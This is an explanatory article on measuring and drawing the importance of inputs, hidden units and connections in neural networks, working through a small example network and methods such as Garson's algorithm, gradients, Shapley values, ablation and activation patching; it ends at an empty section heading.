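# Visualising which inputs, hidden units and connections matter in a neural network

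## What does a picture of a neural network show?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar calculations. It takes in a list of numbers, such as a person's age and blood pressure or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as a price or a probability. Because the result of one calculation goes into the next, people usually draw a network as points joined by lines, called a node-link diagram. The plain version shows how the calculations are connected. Other versions vary the width, colour, size or order of the parts to show how much each one matters to the output.

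### The calculation

In a feedforward network, numbers travel in one direction, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output. The input layer consists of the variables that enter the network, called input features, and the hidden layers consist of hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which is a fixed number belonging to that connection. It adds up the products and another fixed number, its bias, then applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), written max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without activation functions, extra layers would add nothing, because a network of any depth would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

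The weights come from training. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), a paper on software for analysing small networks, defines training as the search for the weights that minimise the prediction error on a dataset. Typically, a program starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, and the network is an equation with its numbers filled in.

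Here is a network small enough to work out by hand, with three input features (x1, x2, x3), two hidden units (h1, h2) and one output (y):

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 + x3)

y = h1 − h2

Nobody trained this network. Its weights are small whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and every bias is zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 2, so y = 1. If the third input changes to −2, h1 is still 3, but the weighted sum in h2 becomes −1. The ReLU turns that into 0, so y = 3.

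The same network also fits into a table of weights, which is how software stores it:

| Hidden unit | weight from x1 | weight from x2 | weight from x3 | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A second table has a single row with the weights into the output, which are 1 from h1 and −1 from h2. In matrix notation, the network is y = v · max(0, Wx + b) + c, where W is the block of six weights above, v is (1, −1), and the biases b and c are zero.

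The node-link diagram puts x1, x2 and x3 in a column on the left, h1 and h2 in the middle and y on the right. Four lines, or edges, connect the inputs to the hidden layer: x1 to h1, x2 to h1, x2 to h2 and x3 to h2. Two more connect h1 and h2 to y. The two zero weights in the table have no line because a weight of zero passes nothing on.

The equation and the tables contain the same information, but the usual drawing contains less. Most diagrams leave out the biases and the activation function, and many leave out the weights too. If the bias of h2 were −5 instead of 0, the drawing would look the same, but the output for the input (1, 1, 1) would change from 1 to 3. Large networks are also hard to draw. A network with 100 inputs, 500 hidden units and one output is tiny by present standards, but a full drawing of it needs 50,500 lines.

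### Structure and importance

An architecture diagram shows only what connects to what. Nearly every paper that describes a new network has one, but there are few conventions for drawing them. *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (2021) observes that diagrams in mechanical and electronic engineering are standardised and complete, whereas a network diagram often covers only the part its creators consider new.

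Readers can therefore disagree even about whether the number of circles means anything. *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (Marshall, Freitas and Jay, 2020) reports how twelve researchers and data scientists interpreted six diagrams from published papers. Ten commented on whether a row of four circles, for example, stood for exactly four numbers. Two took the count literally ("If you have four, it means you have four"). The other eight thought it arbitrary, did not know, or would have checked the text. The sample is too small to estimate how common each reading is, and the research team already knew all the participants. But all twelve had recently read papers from the leading conferences, so inexperience is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

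Even an exact architecture diagram does not show what its parts mean. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) treat a model as an abstract structure, which a diagram can capture, plus the concrete values that fill it in. They point out that individual neurons in such a diagram may have no meaning to an outsider, so any interpretation has to come from something other than the structure. In the example network, x1 might be rainfall and could be labelled as such, but h1 can't be labelled this way until someone has studied what it responds to.

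An importance diagram starts from the same nodes and edges and adds measured quantities. One of the older designs is the neural interpretation diagram, which Özesmi and Özesmi described in 1999. Pizarroso and colleagues explain that the thickness of each line shows the size of the weight and the colour shows its sign. In the example, the line from x1 to h1 would be the thickest, and the line from h2 to y would have the colour for negative weights.

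It is tempting to read such a picture as a map of what matters, but a weight is only one of several quantities that a line or node could display. A weight is a fixed parameter: it has the same value whatever the input. An activation is the value that a node takes for one particular input, so h2 has an activation of 2 for (1, 1, 1) and 0 for (1, 1, −2). An importance score is a derived quantity. Somebody has to choose a definition and calculate it, often from weights and activations together. One simple candidate multiplies each edge's weight by the activation of the node it starts from:

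| Edge | Weight | Product for (1, 1, 1) | Product for (1, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 to h2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| h1 to y | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 to y | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Judged by their weights alone, h1 and h2 matter equally to the output and differ only in sign, but the products show that h2 subtracts 2 from the output in one case and contributes nothing in the other. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use a product of this kind for the edges in their graphs of language models.

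*Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that variable importance has no ground truth, because there are multiple definitions of what makes a variable important. In the example network, two ways of scoring x3 give different results, and both are right because they measure different things. At (1, 1, −2), raising x3 slightly doesn't change y, because h2 stays at zero, so a score based on small changes gives x3 no importance. But replacing x3 with zero raises h2 to 1 and lowers y from 3 to 2.

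### One input or a whole dataset

Any of these scores can be local, describing importance in a single case, or global, describing the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, usually as an average. The two can differ greatly for x3. At (1, 1, 1) a small increase in x3 lowers y by the same amount, but at (1, 1, −2) it has no effect. On this measure, the global importance of x3 therefore depends on how many rows of the dataset have x2 + x3 above zero. Nobody can work that out from the weights alone, and x3's global importance can change with the data even if the network doesn't.

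*Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou, 2026) studies models that use a spectrum, a record of light at many wavelengths, to estimate which gases a distant planet's atmosphere contains. A global statement would be that, across all the atmospheres the model can return, its estimate of carbon dioxide depends most on wavelengths around 4.3 micrometres. This helps check whether the model relies on physically sensible parts of the spectrum. A local statement concerns one planet, and it matters most when the evidence for a gas is weak and the result may depend on a few measurements.

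Clarke and colleagues also distinguish the information that the data carry from the information that a model uses. The two agree when the model is accurate. When they differ, only the second describes the model, and finding it requires probing the model, for instance by altering its input. A picture of a network's importance scores likewise describes only that network. If x3 gets a thin line, the quantity it represents may still matter a great deal in the world.

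Averages can also hide groups that behave differently. *Regional Explanations* proposes a middle course of finding sets of cases with similar importance and giving each case the score of its set. For x3, the obvious split is between rows where x2 + x3 is above zero and rows where it is below. In language models, the choice between local and global also affects how readable the graph is. Ameisen and colleagues mostly draw a separate graph for each prompt (the text given to the model), because the weights that apply across all prompts include many connections that interfere with one another and are often harder to interpret.

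### Two meanings of "feature"

In statistics and most of machine learning, a feature is a variable that goes into the model, like x1. Among researchers who study the insides of networks, it usually means a pattern that the model has learned to represent. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, uses both meanings. It refers to the "input features" that most influence an output, and it also defines a feature as a structure in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept. The terms "input feature" and "learned feature" distinguish the two. Some sciences have a third meaning. In astronomy, a spectral feature is a stretch of the spectrum that reveals a physical effect. It spans several neighbouring wavelength bins, each of which is one input feature of the model.

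The second meaning is itself unsettled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element that a second model extracts from those activations, or a node in a circuit (the part of a network that produces some behaviour). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe another confusion, between a component inside the model and what it stands for, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Which vehicles a model uses and which contents it represents are separate research questions, and using one word for both vehicle and content makes the questions easy to mix up.

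Sometimes a hidden unit nearly corresponds to one learned feature. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected networks that process text and found single hidden units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. More often, one hidden unit responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. This happens in a mild form in the example network, where h1 equals 2 for both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so you can't tell from its activation alone which input feature was present. If a diagram of a large model had a circle for every hidden unit, it would be full of nodes that nobody could label. Researchers therefore often train a second model to extract learned features and draw those instead.

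### Who uses these displays

Scientists who fit small networks to measurements want to know which variables the fitted model relies on. One reason is that unnecessary inputs make a network more complex and can worsen its fit. Pizarroso and colleagues describe importance measures as a way to find inputs to remove. Another reason is to check whether a network can be trusted. Astronomers, for example, have to train their networks on simulated spectra of planetary atmospheres because real ones are so scarce, and a network could pick up the simulation's assumptions. The largest uniform collections of real spectra number only in the tens. Clarke and colleagues tried their importance measure on an established physics-based method, where they had independent expectations of what should matter, before trying it on a neural network. For the gases that the models could pin down, the scores matched those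 expectations.

Developers have more everyday uses. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of a handbook for machine learning in the programming language R, notes that a model's unexpected dependence on one feature may point to a flaw in the data or the model. *Methods Overview*, from Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, suggests examining the prediction with the largest error to find out whether the case was hard, the model was weak or the data point had the wrong label. Scores for input features are often enough for this work, but they do not show how the network combines its inputs. Barez and colleagues consider them insufficient on their own for explaining the internal computation.

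Researchers who study language models want to see that internal computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". Their graph had three main paths to the output, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path passed through learned features for producing that word's first letter. The word National had almost no influence in the graph. They hypothesise that it acts mainly on the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. Their method does not explain these patterns.

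## How is the importance of an input calculated?

Some importance scores are calculated from the weights of a trained network, and others by running the network on data and measuring how the output changes when an input changes. Scores based on weights need no data and almost no computing, and they are still common in applied science.

### Scores read from the weights

In 1991, Garson published an algorithm that gives every input feature a percentage. It works for networks with one hidden layer. Let w_ih be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v_h the weight from h to the output. For each hidden unit, the algorithm multiplies the size of every incoming weight by the size of the outgoing weight, ignoring signs. It then divides each product by the sum of the products for that unit:

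share of i in h = |w_ih|·|v_h| / Σ_j |w_jh|·|v_h|

Finally, it adds up each input's shares over all the hidden units and rescales the totals to 100%.

With a single output, the outgoing weight has no effect because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. It cancels, leaving |w_ih| / Σ_j |w_jh|. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* before applying the algorithm to their own network. The cancellation is easy to overlook in software such as *R/NeuralNetTools_gar.R*, the source file for Garson's algorithm in an R package, which multiplies by the outgoing weights in one step and divides them out in a later one.

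In the example network, x1's share of h1 is two thirds and x2's is one third, while x2 and x3 each have a half share of h2. The shares add up to 0.67 for x1, 0.83 for x2 and 0.5 for x3, which rescale to 33.3%, 41.7% and 25%. If the weight from h2 to y were −100 instead of −1, x1 would hardly matter whenever h2 was active, but the percentages would stay the same. A modified version of the algorithm multiplies each share by the absolute value of the outgoing weight, |v_h|, after the division. With the weight of −100, it gives x1 only 0.7%.

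Olden and Jackson proposed a different score in 2002, the connection weight approach. It multiplies the weight into each hidden unit by the weight out of it, keeps the sign, and adds up the products:

importance of i = Σ_h w_ih·v_h

For x1 the sum is 2·1 + 0·(−1) = 2. For x2 it is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, and for x3 it is −1.

Garson's algorithm ranks x2 first, while the connection weight approach gives it zero importance. x2 affects the output y through two paths, one through h1 that raises y and one through h2 that lowers it. Garson's algorithm counts the size of both paths, while in the connection weight approach they cancel. When both hidden units are above zero, the paths do cancel, and changing x2 slightly has no effect on y. But when h2 is at zero, only the path through h1 is left, and a slight increase in x2 raises y. Neither method distinguishes these cases, because neither uses the activations.

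Both scores also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose x1 is a length, converted from metres to decimetres. Its values become ten times larger, so the weight of 2 has to become 0.2 for the network to give the same predictions. Garson's percentage for x1 then falls from 33.3% to 8.3%, and its connection weight sum falls from 2 to 0.2. Researchers usually rescale all inputs to a common range before training, which greatly reduces this problem, but there are several ways to rescale them. *Normalization Influence* criticises weight-based methods, including Garson's, for ignoring such preprocessing.

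The choice of method can reverse a ranking in practice. Ding and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes a dye from water. Its inputs were the ratio of the two enzymes, the concentration of the dye (the substrate) and the concentration of the product. They published all the weights and three sets of scores:

| Input | Garson | Modified Garson | Connection weight sum |
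|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme ratio | 20.9% | 55.0% | 28.0 |
| Substrate | 52.3% | 37.8% | 10.2 |
| Product | 26.7% | 7.2% | −3.6 |

The enzyme ratio moves from last to first in importance when the calculation includes the outgoing weights. Nearly all of the change comes from one hidden unit, whose outgoing weight of 12.8 is 18 times the next largest.

Connection weight sums can also be misleading. The sum for the substrate is positive, but when Ding and colleagues varied the inputs of the same network, the predicted speed fell as the substrate concentration rose. The unit with the large outgoing weight is a likely cause. Its bias is 5.0 and the inputs run from −1 to 1, so its weighted total lies between 1.2 and 8.8. Networks of this kind usually have S-shaped activation functions, which are almost flat over most of that range. A unit whose output barely changes can contribute little to the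 differences between predictions, even if its outgoing weight is large.

### The 2004 comparison and its critics

By the early 2000s, ecologists had so many methods to choose from that several groups compared them. *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (De Oña and Garrido, 2014) describes how Gevrey and colleagues applied seven methods to ecological field data in 2003 and judged one based on partial derivatives to be the best. But nobody could check the results, because the true importance of the variables in those data was unknown.

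In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) used simulated data instead. They set the numerical relationships in the data themselves, trained networks on it, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. They tested the methods from the 2003 study, which included Garson's algorithm, partial derivatives, adding noise to one input at a time, and rebuilding the network with inputs added or removed. They also tested the connection weight approach, which Olden had helped to develop. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods, and it was the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's algorithm, then the most popular method in ecology, performed worst.

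How well this result applies to other data depends on the relationships in the simulation. If the response is a weighted sum of the inputs, a well-trained network will behave much like a weighted sum too, and connection weight products work particularly well. They work less well when an input raises the response in some circumstances and lowers it in others, because the products along opposing paths cancel out.

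Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, built datasets with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships (in collinear data, some inputs nearly duplicate others). Their method replaces one input at a time with random values and records how much worse the network predicts. It ranked the inputs correctly in every dataset and did at least as well as connection weights. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most of the earlier comparisons shared a set of methodological flaws. In Fischer's simulation, Garson's algorithm beat the connection weight approach in every sample, the opposite of the 2004 result. Taken together, the studies give no reason to prefer either of these two methods in general. Their algebra is a more reliable basis for comparing them, because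 it holds for any data. Garson's algorithm leaves out the outgoing weight, and the connection weight approach lets opposite signs cancel.

Garson's algorithm is still in use. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* (Hu, Song and Peng, 2026) applied it to a network trained on 10,885 questionnaires from the Chinese city of Wuhan. The network predicted respondents' happiness from ratings of 54 aspects of their surroundings, grouped into eight categories. The paper's printed formula for Garson's method omits the outgoing weights. The health and comfort category ranked first with 25.6%, followed by safety with 17.7%. The paper describes these two categories as explaining 43% of the model's variance, but Garson's percentages are shares of the weights, not of the variance.

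The number of questions in each category also affects the ranking. Nine of the 54 questions concern safety, so safety would get 16.7% even if every question had the same share. Its actual 17.7% is therefore weak evidence that safety matters more to residents than other things do. Hu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the city prioritise safety infrastructure, among other measures.

### Scores based on slopes

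To take the activations into account, one has to run the network. The partial derivative of the output with respect to x_i is the slope of the output as x_i changes slightly and all the other inputs keep the values they have in that case. With one hidden layer and a plain sum at the output, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂y/∂x_i = Σ_h v_h · φ′(z_h) · w_ih

Here z_h is the weighted total in hidden unit h, including the bias, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function at that total. For a ReLU, this slope is 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the formula becomes the connection weight sum over only the active hidden units. At (1, 1, 1), both hidden units are active, and the slopes for the three inputs are 2, 0 and −1, the same as the connection weight sums. At (1, 1, −2), h2 is inactive, and the slopes for the inputs are 2, 1 and 0.

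The NeuralSens software calculates these slopes for every row of a dataset, then summarises them in three numbers. The mean shows the typical direction of the effect, and the standard deviation shows how much the effect varies between rows. The third number is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared slope, which measures the size of the effect without letting positive and negative slopes cancel. Here are the results for a dataset that consists only of the two cases above:

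| Input | Slope at (1, 1, 1) | Slope at (1, 1, −2) | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| x3 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

*Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2023) explains how to read the mean and standard deviation together. A standard deviation near zero with a mean clearly different from zero indicates a linear effect. If both are near zero, the input has no effect, and a large standard deviation indicates a nonlinear effect. By this rule, x1 has a linear effect, which is true for these two rows. It would not be true if the dataset also had rows where 2·x1 + x2 was negative, because h1 would be inactive for those rows.

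The same paper draws attention to inputs that matter a great deal in a few cases and hardly at all in the rest. Suppose one input has a slope of 10 in one row out of a hundred and 0 in the others, while another has a slope of 1 in every row. Both have a root mean square of 1. To distinguish such inputs, the paper proposes plotting a family of averages, from the ordinary mean of the absolute slopes, through the root mean square, to the largest single slope. These three values are 0.1, 1 and 10 for the first input, and all 1 for the second.

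Slopes depend on the units of the inputs, as weights do, so the NeuralSens paper by Pizarroso and colleagues advises putting the inputs on a common scale first. It also claims that the slopes will be the same however the network was trained, as long as it predicts accurately enough. De Oña and Garrido's results give reason not to rely on this. They used a survey in which 858 bus passengers in Granada rated 12 aspects of the service, and trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With partial derivatives, the relative importance of any of the 12 aspects could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the network. Survey answers are noisy, and two networks can make similar predictions at the data points but have different slopes there.

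### From a slope to a contribution

A slope describes what a small change would do. It doesn't show how much an input contributed to a particular output. A simple way to get a contribution is to multiply the slope by the value of the input:

gradient times input = x_i · ∂y/∂x_i

This gives scores of (2, 0, −1) for the input (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) for the input (1, 1, −2), so x2 contributes only in the second case. The scores add up to the output in both cases (1 and 3), but only because the example network has no biases.

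At (1, 1, −2), x3 gets a score of 0 even though it keeps h2 switched off. This is a known weakness of using slopes to measure importance. Fluri notes in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* that ReLUs set slopes to zero, and that a feature can also get a score of zero once its effect has levelled off.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduce the problem by looking at more than one point. The method starts from a baseline b, an input chosen to represent "nothing in particular", and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. All the inputs change together along the way. The score is the average slope along the line, multiplied by the distance that the input has moved:

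IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice, a program averages the slope at a few dozen points instead of solving the integral. The scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If it is (0, 0, 0), the scores at (1, 1, −2) are again (2, 1, 0), because h2 stays inactive along the whole line. If it is (1, 1, 1), only x3 changes. The slope with respect to x3 is −1 over the first two thirds of the line, where h2 is active, and 0 after that. The average slope is −2/3 and x3 changes by −3, so x3 scores 2 and the other two inputs score 0.

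### Scores based on replacing inputs

Another approach replaces an input with some other value instead of using slopes. At (1, 1, −2), setting one input to zero while keeping the other two unchanged lowers the output by 2 for x1, by 1 for x2 and by 1 for x3. These reductions add up to 4, although the output was only 3. The effects of x2 and x3 overlap, because x2 can only switch h2 on if x3 does not prevent it.

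Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide up such joint effects. They treat the inputs as players who join a game one after another, and record how much the output changes when each one joins. Because that change depends on who has joined already, the method averages over every possible order. With F as the set of all inputs and S as the set of those that have already joined, the formula is

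φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the example, let the inputs that have not joined be zero. If x2 joins before x3, it raises h1 and h2 equally and adds nothing, and x3 then adds 1 by switching h2 off. If x3 joins first, it adds nothing and x2 adds 1. Each situation occurs in half of the orders, so both inputs get 0.5. The table shows how the scores for this one case differ:

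| Score at (1, 1, −2) | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Setting one input to zero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The disagreements come from what each method compares the case with, and from how it treats an effect that two inputs produce together.

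Exact Shapley values soon take too long to compute as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs have 8 possible sets, but the 54 questionnaire items from Wuhan would have about 18 quadrillion, so programs use a random sample of these sets. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP method, the best-known way of applying Shapley values to machine learning, also assumes that the inputs are independent, which Fluri calls a strong assumption for real data.

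Permutation importance is a global score and concerns the network's errors. It shuffles the values of one input between the rows of a dataset, leaves all the other columns alone, and measures how much the prediction error E grows:

PI_i = E(with column i shuffled) − E(with the original data)

If the correct answers for the two earlier cases, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −2), are 1 and 3, the network makes no errors. Swapping the two values of x3 swaps the predictions and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4. Swapping the values of x1 or x2 changes nothing, because each has the same value in both cases. So x1 has a permutation importance of zero in this dataset, even though it has the steepest slope. The score measures how much the network's accuracy depends on differences that occur in the data.

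Methods that replace values can create cases that never occur. If a dataset contains people's height and weight, shuffling the weights between people will produce some very tall people who weigh as little as a child. The network wasn't trained on anyone like that, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Fluri describes this as forcing the model to extrapolate beyond the data. Using slopes at the actual data points avoids the problem, but a path from a baseline to an input can also run through unrealistic cases.

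### How can a score be tested?

Simulated data provide the most direct test, as in the 2004 comparison. More recently, Fluri used simulated data to compare five methods, including integrated gradients, sampled Shapley values and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares every neuron's activation with its value for a baseline input and passes the differences back to the inputs. The correct weights were known because the simulated response was a weighted sum of the relevant inputs plus noise, passed through an S-shaped curve. Some datasets also had ten spurious inputs, which did not influence the response but could correlate with the inputs that did, and some had five more inputs that were completely unrelated.

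The scores matched the true weights well when the inputs were weakly correlated, but much less well as the correlation increased. The unrelated inputs barely worsened the match. DeepLIFT did best on most datasets, but sampled Shapley values did better than it on the more complex ones.

Correlation between inputs makes this kind of test harder to interpret. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a network can predict well using either, and it may learn to use the one with no influence in the simulation. A score that describes the network accurately would then count as wrong. Some of the decline Fluri measured may therefore come from what the networks learned rather than from errors in the scores.

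A deletion test checks the scores against the network's output, so it doesn't need a known answer. It removes the inputs in order of their scores, usually by setting them to zero or to their average, and records how quickly the output changes. If the highest-scoring inputs matter most, removing them should have the largest effect. At (1, 1, 1), gradient times input passes the test, because setting x1, x2 or x3 to zero lowers the output by 2, 0 and −1 respectively, exactly matching the scores. At (1, 1, −2), it fails for x3, which has a score of 0 even though setting it to zero changes the output by 1. However, the test creates unrealistic cases, as the replacement methods do, and it tends to favour scores that use the same replacement value as the test.

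A related measure, infidelity, is based on how well the scores predict the changes in the output when many small random changes are made to the input. In Fluri's simulations, DeepLIFT was the best at recovering the true weights on most datasets but did poorly on infidelity, so a single test result isn't enough to choose a method by.

Another test replaces some of the trained weights with random numbers. The new network computes something different, so the importance scores should change. If they don't, they can't be describing what the network learned. Garson's algorithm always fails this test when the random numbers replace the outgoing weights, because its scores don't depend on them. The weights from h1 and h2 to y could be 1 and −1, or 5 and 0.1, and x2 would still get 41.7%. A method can also pass the test and still give misleading scores. Connection weight sums change with the outgoing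 weights, but they give x2 a score of 0 in the trained network, where it sometimes matters.

When no correct answer is available, researchers often check whether different methods agree. De Oña and Garrido did this with the bus survey, using connection weights, partial derivatives and two methods that vary the inputs. On individual networks, the rankings differed widely. When they averaged each method's scores over all 50 networks, the four rankings were similar and resembled the results other researchers had obtained with different techniques. Averaging evidently removes much of the noise from the random starting weights. But it can't remove an error that the methods share, and the average describes the 50 networks as a group, not any one network someone might want to draw.

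## How is the importance of a hidden unit or a connection calculated?

Scores for input features show which inputs a network depends on, but not how it combines them. To find that out, researchers score the hidden units and connections. Most methods are adapted from those used for inputs. They either remove a unit or connection and measure how the output changes, or use gradients to estimate the change.

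### Hidden units

An ablation replaces the activation of a hidden unit h with some other value c, while the rest of the network runs as usual:

ablation score of h = f(x) − f(x, with h set to c)

The value c can be zero, h's average activation over a dataset, or its activation for another input, which researchers call a resampled value. At (1, 1, 1), the example network outputs 1. Setting h1 to zero would lower the output to −2, so h1 scores 3. Setting h2 to zero would raise the output to 3, so h2 scores −2.

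Mean and resampled values require a dataset. With the two cases from before, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −2), the scores at (1, 1, 1) are:

| Replacement value | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | −2 |
| Mean over the two cases | 0 | −1 |
| Value from (1, 1, −2) | 0 | −2 |

With zeros, h1 matters more than h2. With the other values, h1 doesn't matter at all, because its activation is 3 in both cases and the replacement is also 3. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resampled values delete only the information that varies across the dataset. That is often what researchers want. If every text in a dataset calls for a name as the next word, resampling leaves alone whatever makes the model produce a name and isolates the parts that determine which name. Zero is also an arbitrary value for many units in a language model,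 and setting a unit to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Ablation takes a separate run of the network for every hidden unit. A cheaper estimate multiplies the activation by the slope of the output with respect to it:

activation times gradient = h · ∂f/∂h

This is the score zero ablation would give if the slope stayed constant as the unit's activation went to zero. The slope is constant in the example because h1 and h2 go straight into a weighted sum, so the scores are again 3·1 = 3 and 2·(−1) = −2.

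In deeper networks, the slope can change as h rises from 0, so the score can be too low or too high. If the next layer computes min(h, 1) and h is 2, the output has risen from 0 to 1, but the slope at h = 2 is zero, so the score is 0. If the next layer computes max(0, h − 1) and h is 1.1, the output is only 0.1, but the score is 1.1.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance as a remedy. It extends integrated gradients, which average the slopes on the straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x. By the chain rule, the slope for input i is a sum with one term for every unit in a given hidden layer. Conductance keeps the term for one unit:

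Cond_i^h = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα

with both slopes taken at the point b + α(x − b). Adding up the conductances of one unit over all inputs gives the unit's total importance. In the two small cases above, the totals are 1 and 0.1, exactly the changes in the output. Adding them up over all the units in a layer gives the integrated gradients score of the input. For the example network at (1, 1, 1), with an all-zero baseline, the results are:

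| Input | Through h1 | Through h2 | Total for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total for the unit | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Integrated gradients give only the last column, in which x2 has no importance. Conductance also gives the columns for h1 and h2, which show the two opposing effects of x2 separately. The totals for the units add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at (1, 1, 1) and the output at the baseline.

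Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of hidden units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. For 100 images, they compared the scores of the top filters with the effect of ablating each filter. The correlation with the ablation results was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that the test favours activation times gradient because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient.

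In another test, they trained classifiers on only the highest-scoring filters. With five filters, the classifiers were right 69% of the time when the filters were chosen by conductance and 57% when they were chosen by activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the figures were 88% and 84%, a gap that could be due to chance with about 400 test images. Conductance seems most useful for picking a few units, though it takes more computing.

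### Connections

The simplest score for an edge is the size of its weight, which a neural interpretation diagram shows. This score doesn't use the data, and it depends on how the network is scaled. Multiplying the weights into h1 by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 would change the scores of those edges but leave every prediction the same. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, an edge has no single weight to measure, because it carries a learned function.

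Weight times activation uses the data and gives the amount that an edge passes to the next node. But an amount passed to a hidden unit may raise or lower the final output, depending on what comes after. At (1, 1, 1), for example, x2 passes 1 to both h1 and h2, so the two products are the same even if h1 and h2 affect the output differently.

Activation patching measures the effect on the output directly. It needs two inputs, the one under study (the clean input) and one for comparison (the corrupted input). The network runs on the clean input, except that one edge delivers the amount e′ that it would deliver for the corrupted input, instead of its own amount e:

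patching score of an edge = f(x) − f(x, with e set to e′)

Here are the results for the example network, with (0, 0, 0) as the corrupted input:

| Edge | Weight | Weight times activation | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x3 to h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h1 to y | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 to y | −1 | −2 | −2 |

If the edge from x2 to h1 delivers 0, h1 falls from 3 to 2 and y falls from 1 to 0, so the edge scores 1. If the edge from x2 to h2 delivers 0, h2 falls from 2 to 1 and y rises from 1 to 2, so that edge scores −1. A diagram that shows only x2's score of 0 would make it look as if the network does not use x2, whereas drawing these two edges in different colours would show their opposite effects.

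In language models, the edges connect larger parts. Most language models are transformers, whose main components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which are small feedforward networks. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so researchers draw an edge from each component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Activation patching would require running the model once per edge for every pair of texts. A typical pair is "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is".

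### Scoring all edges at once

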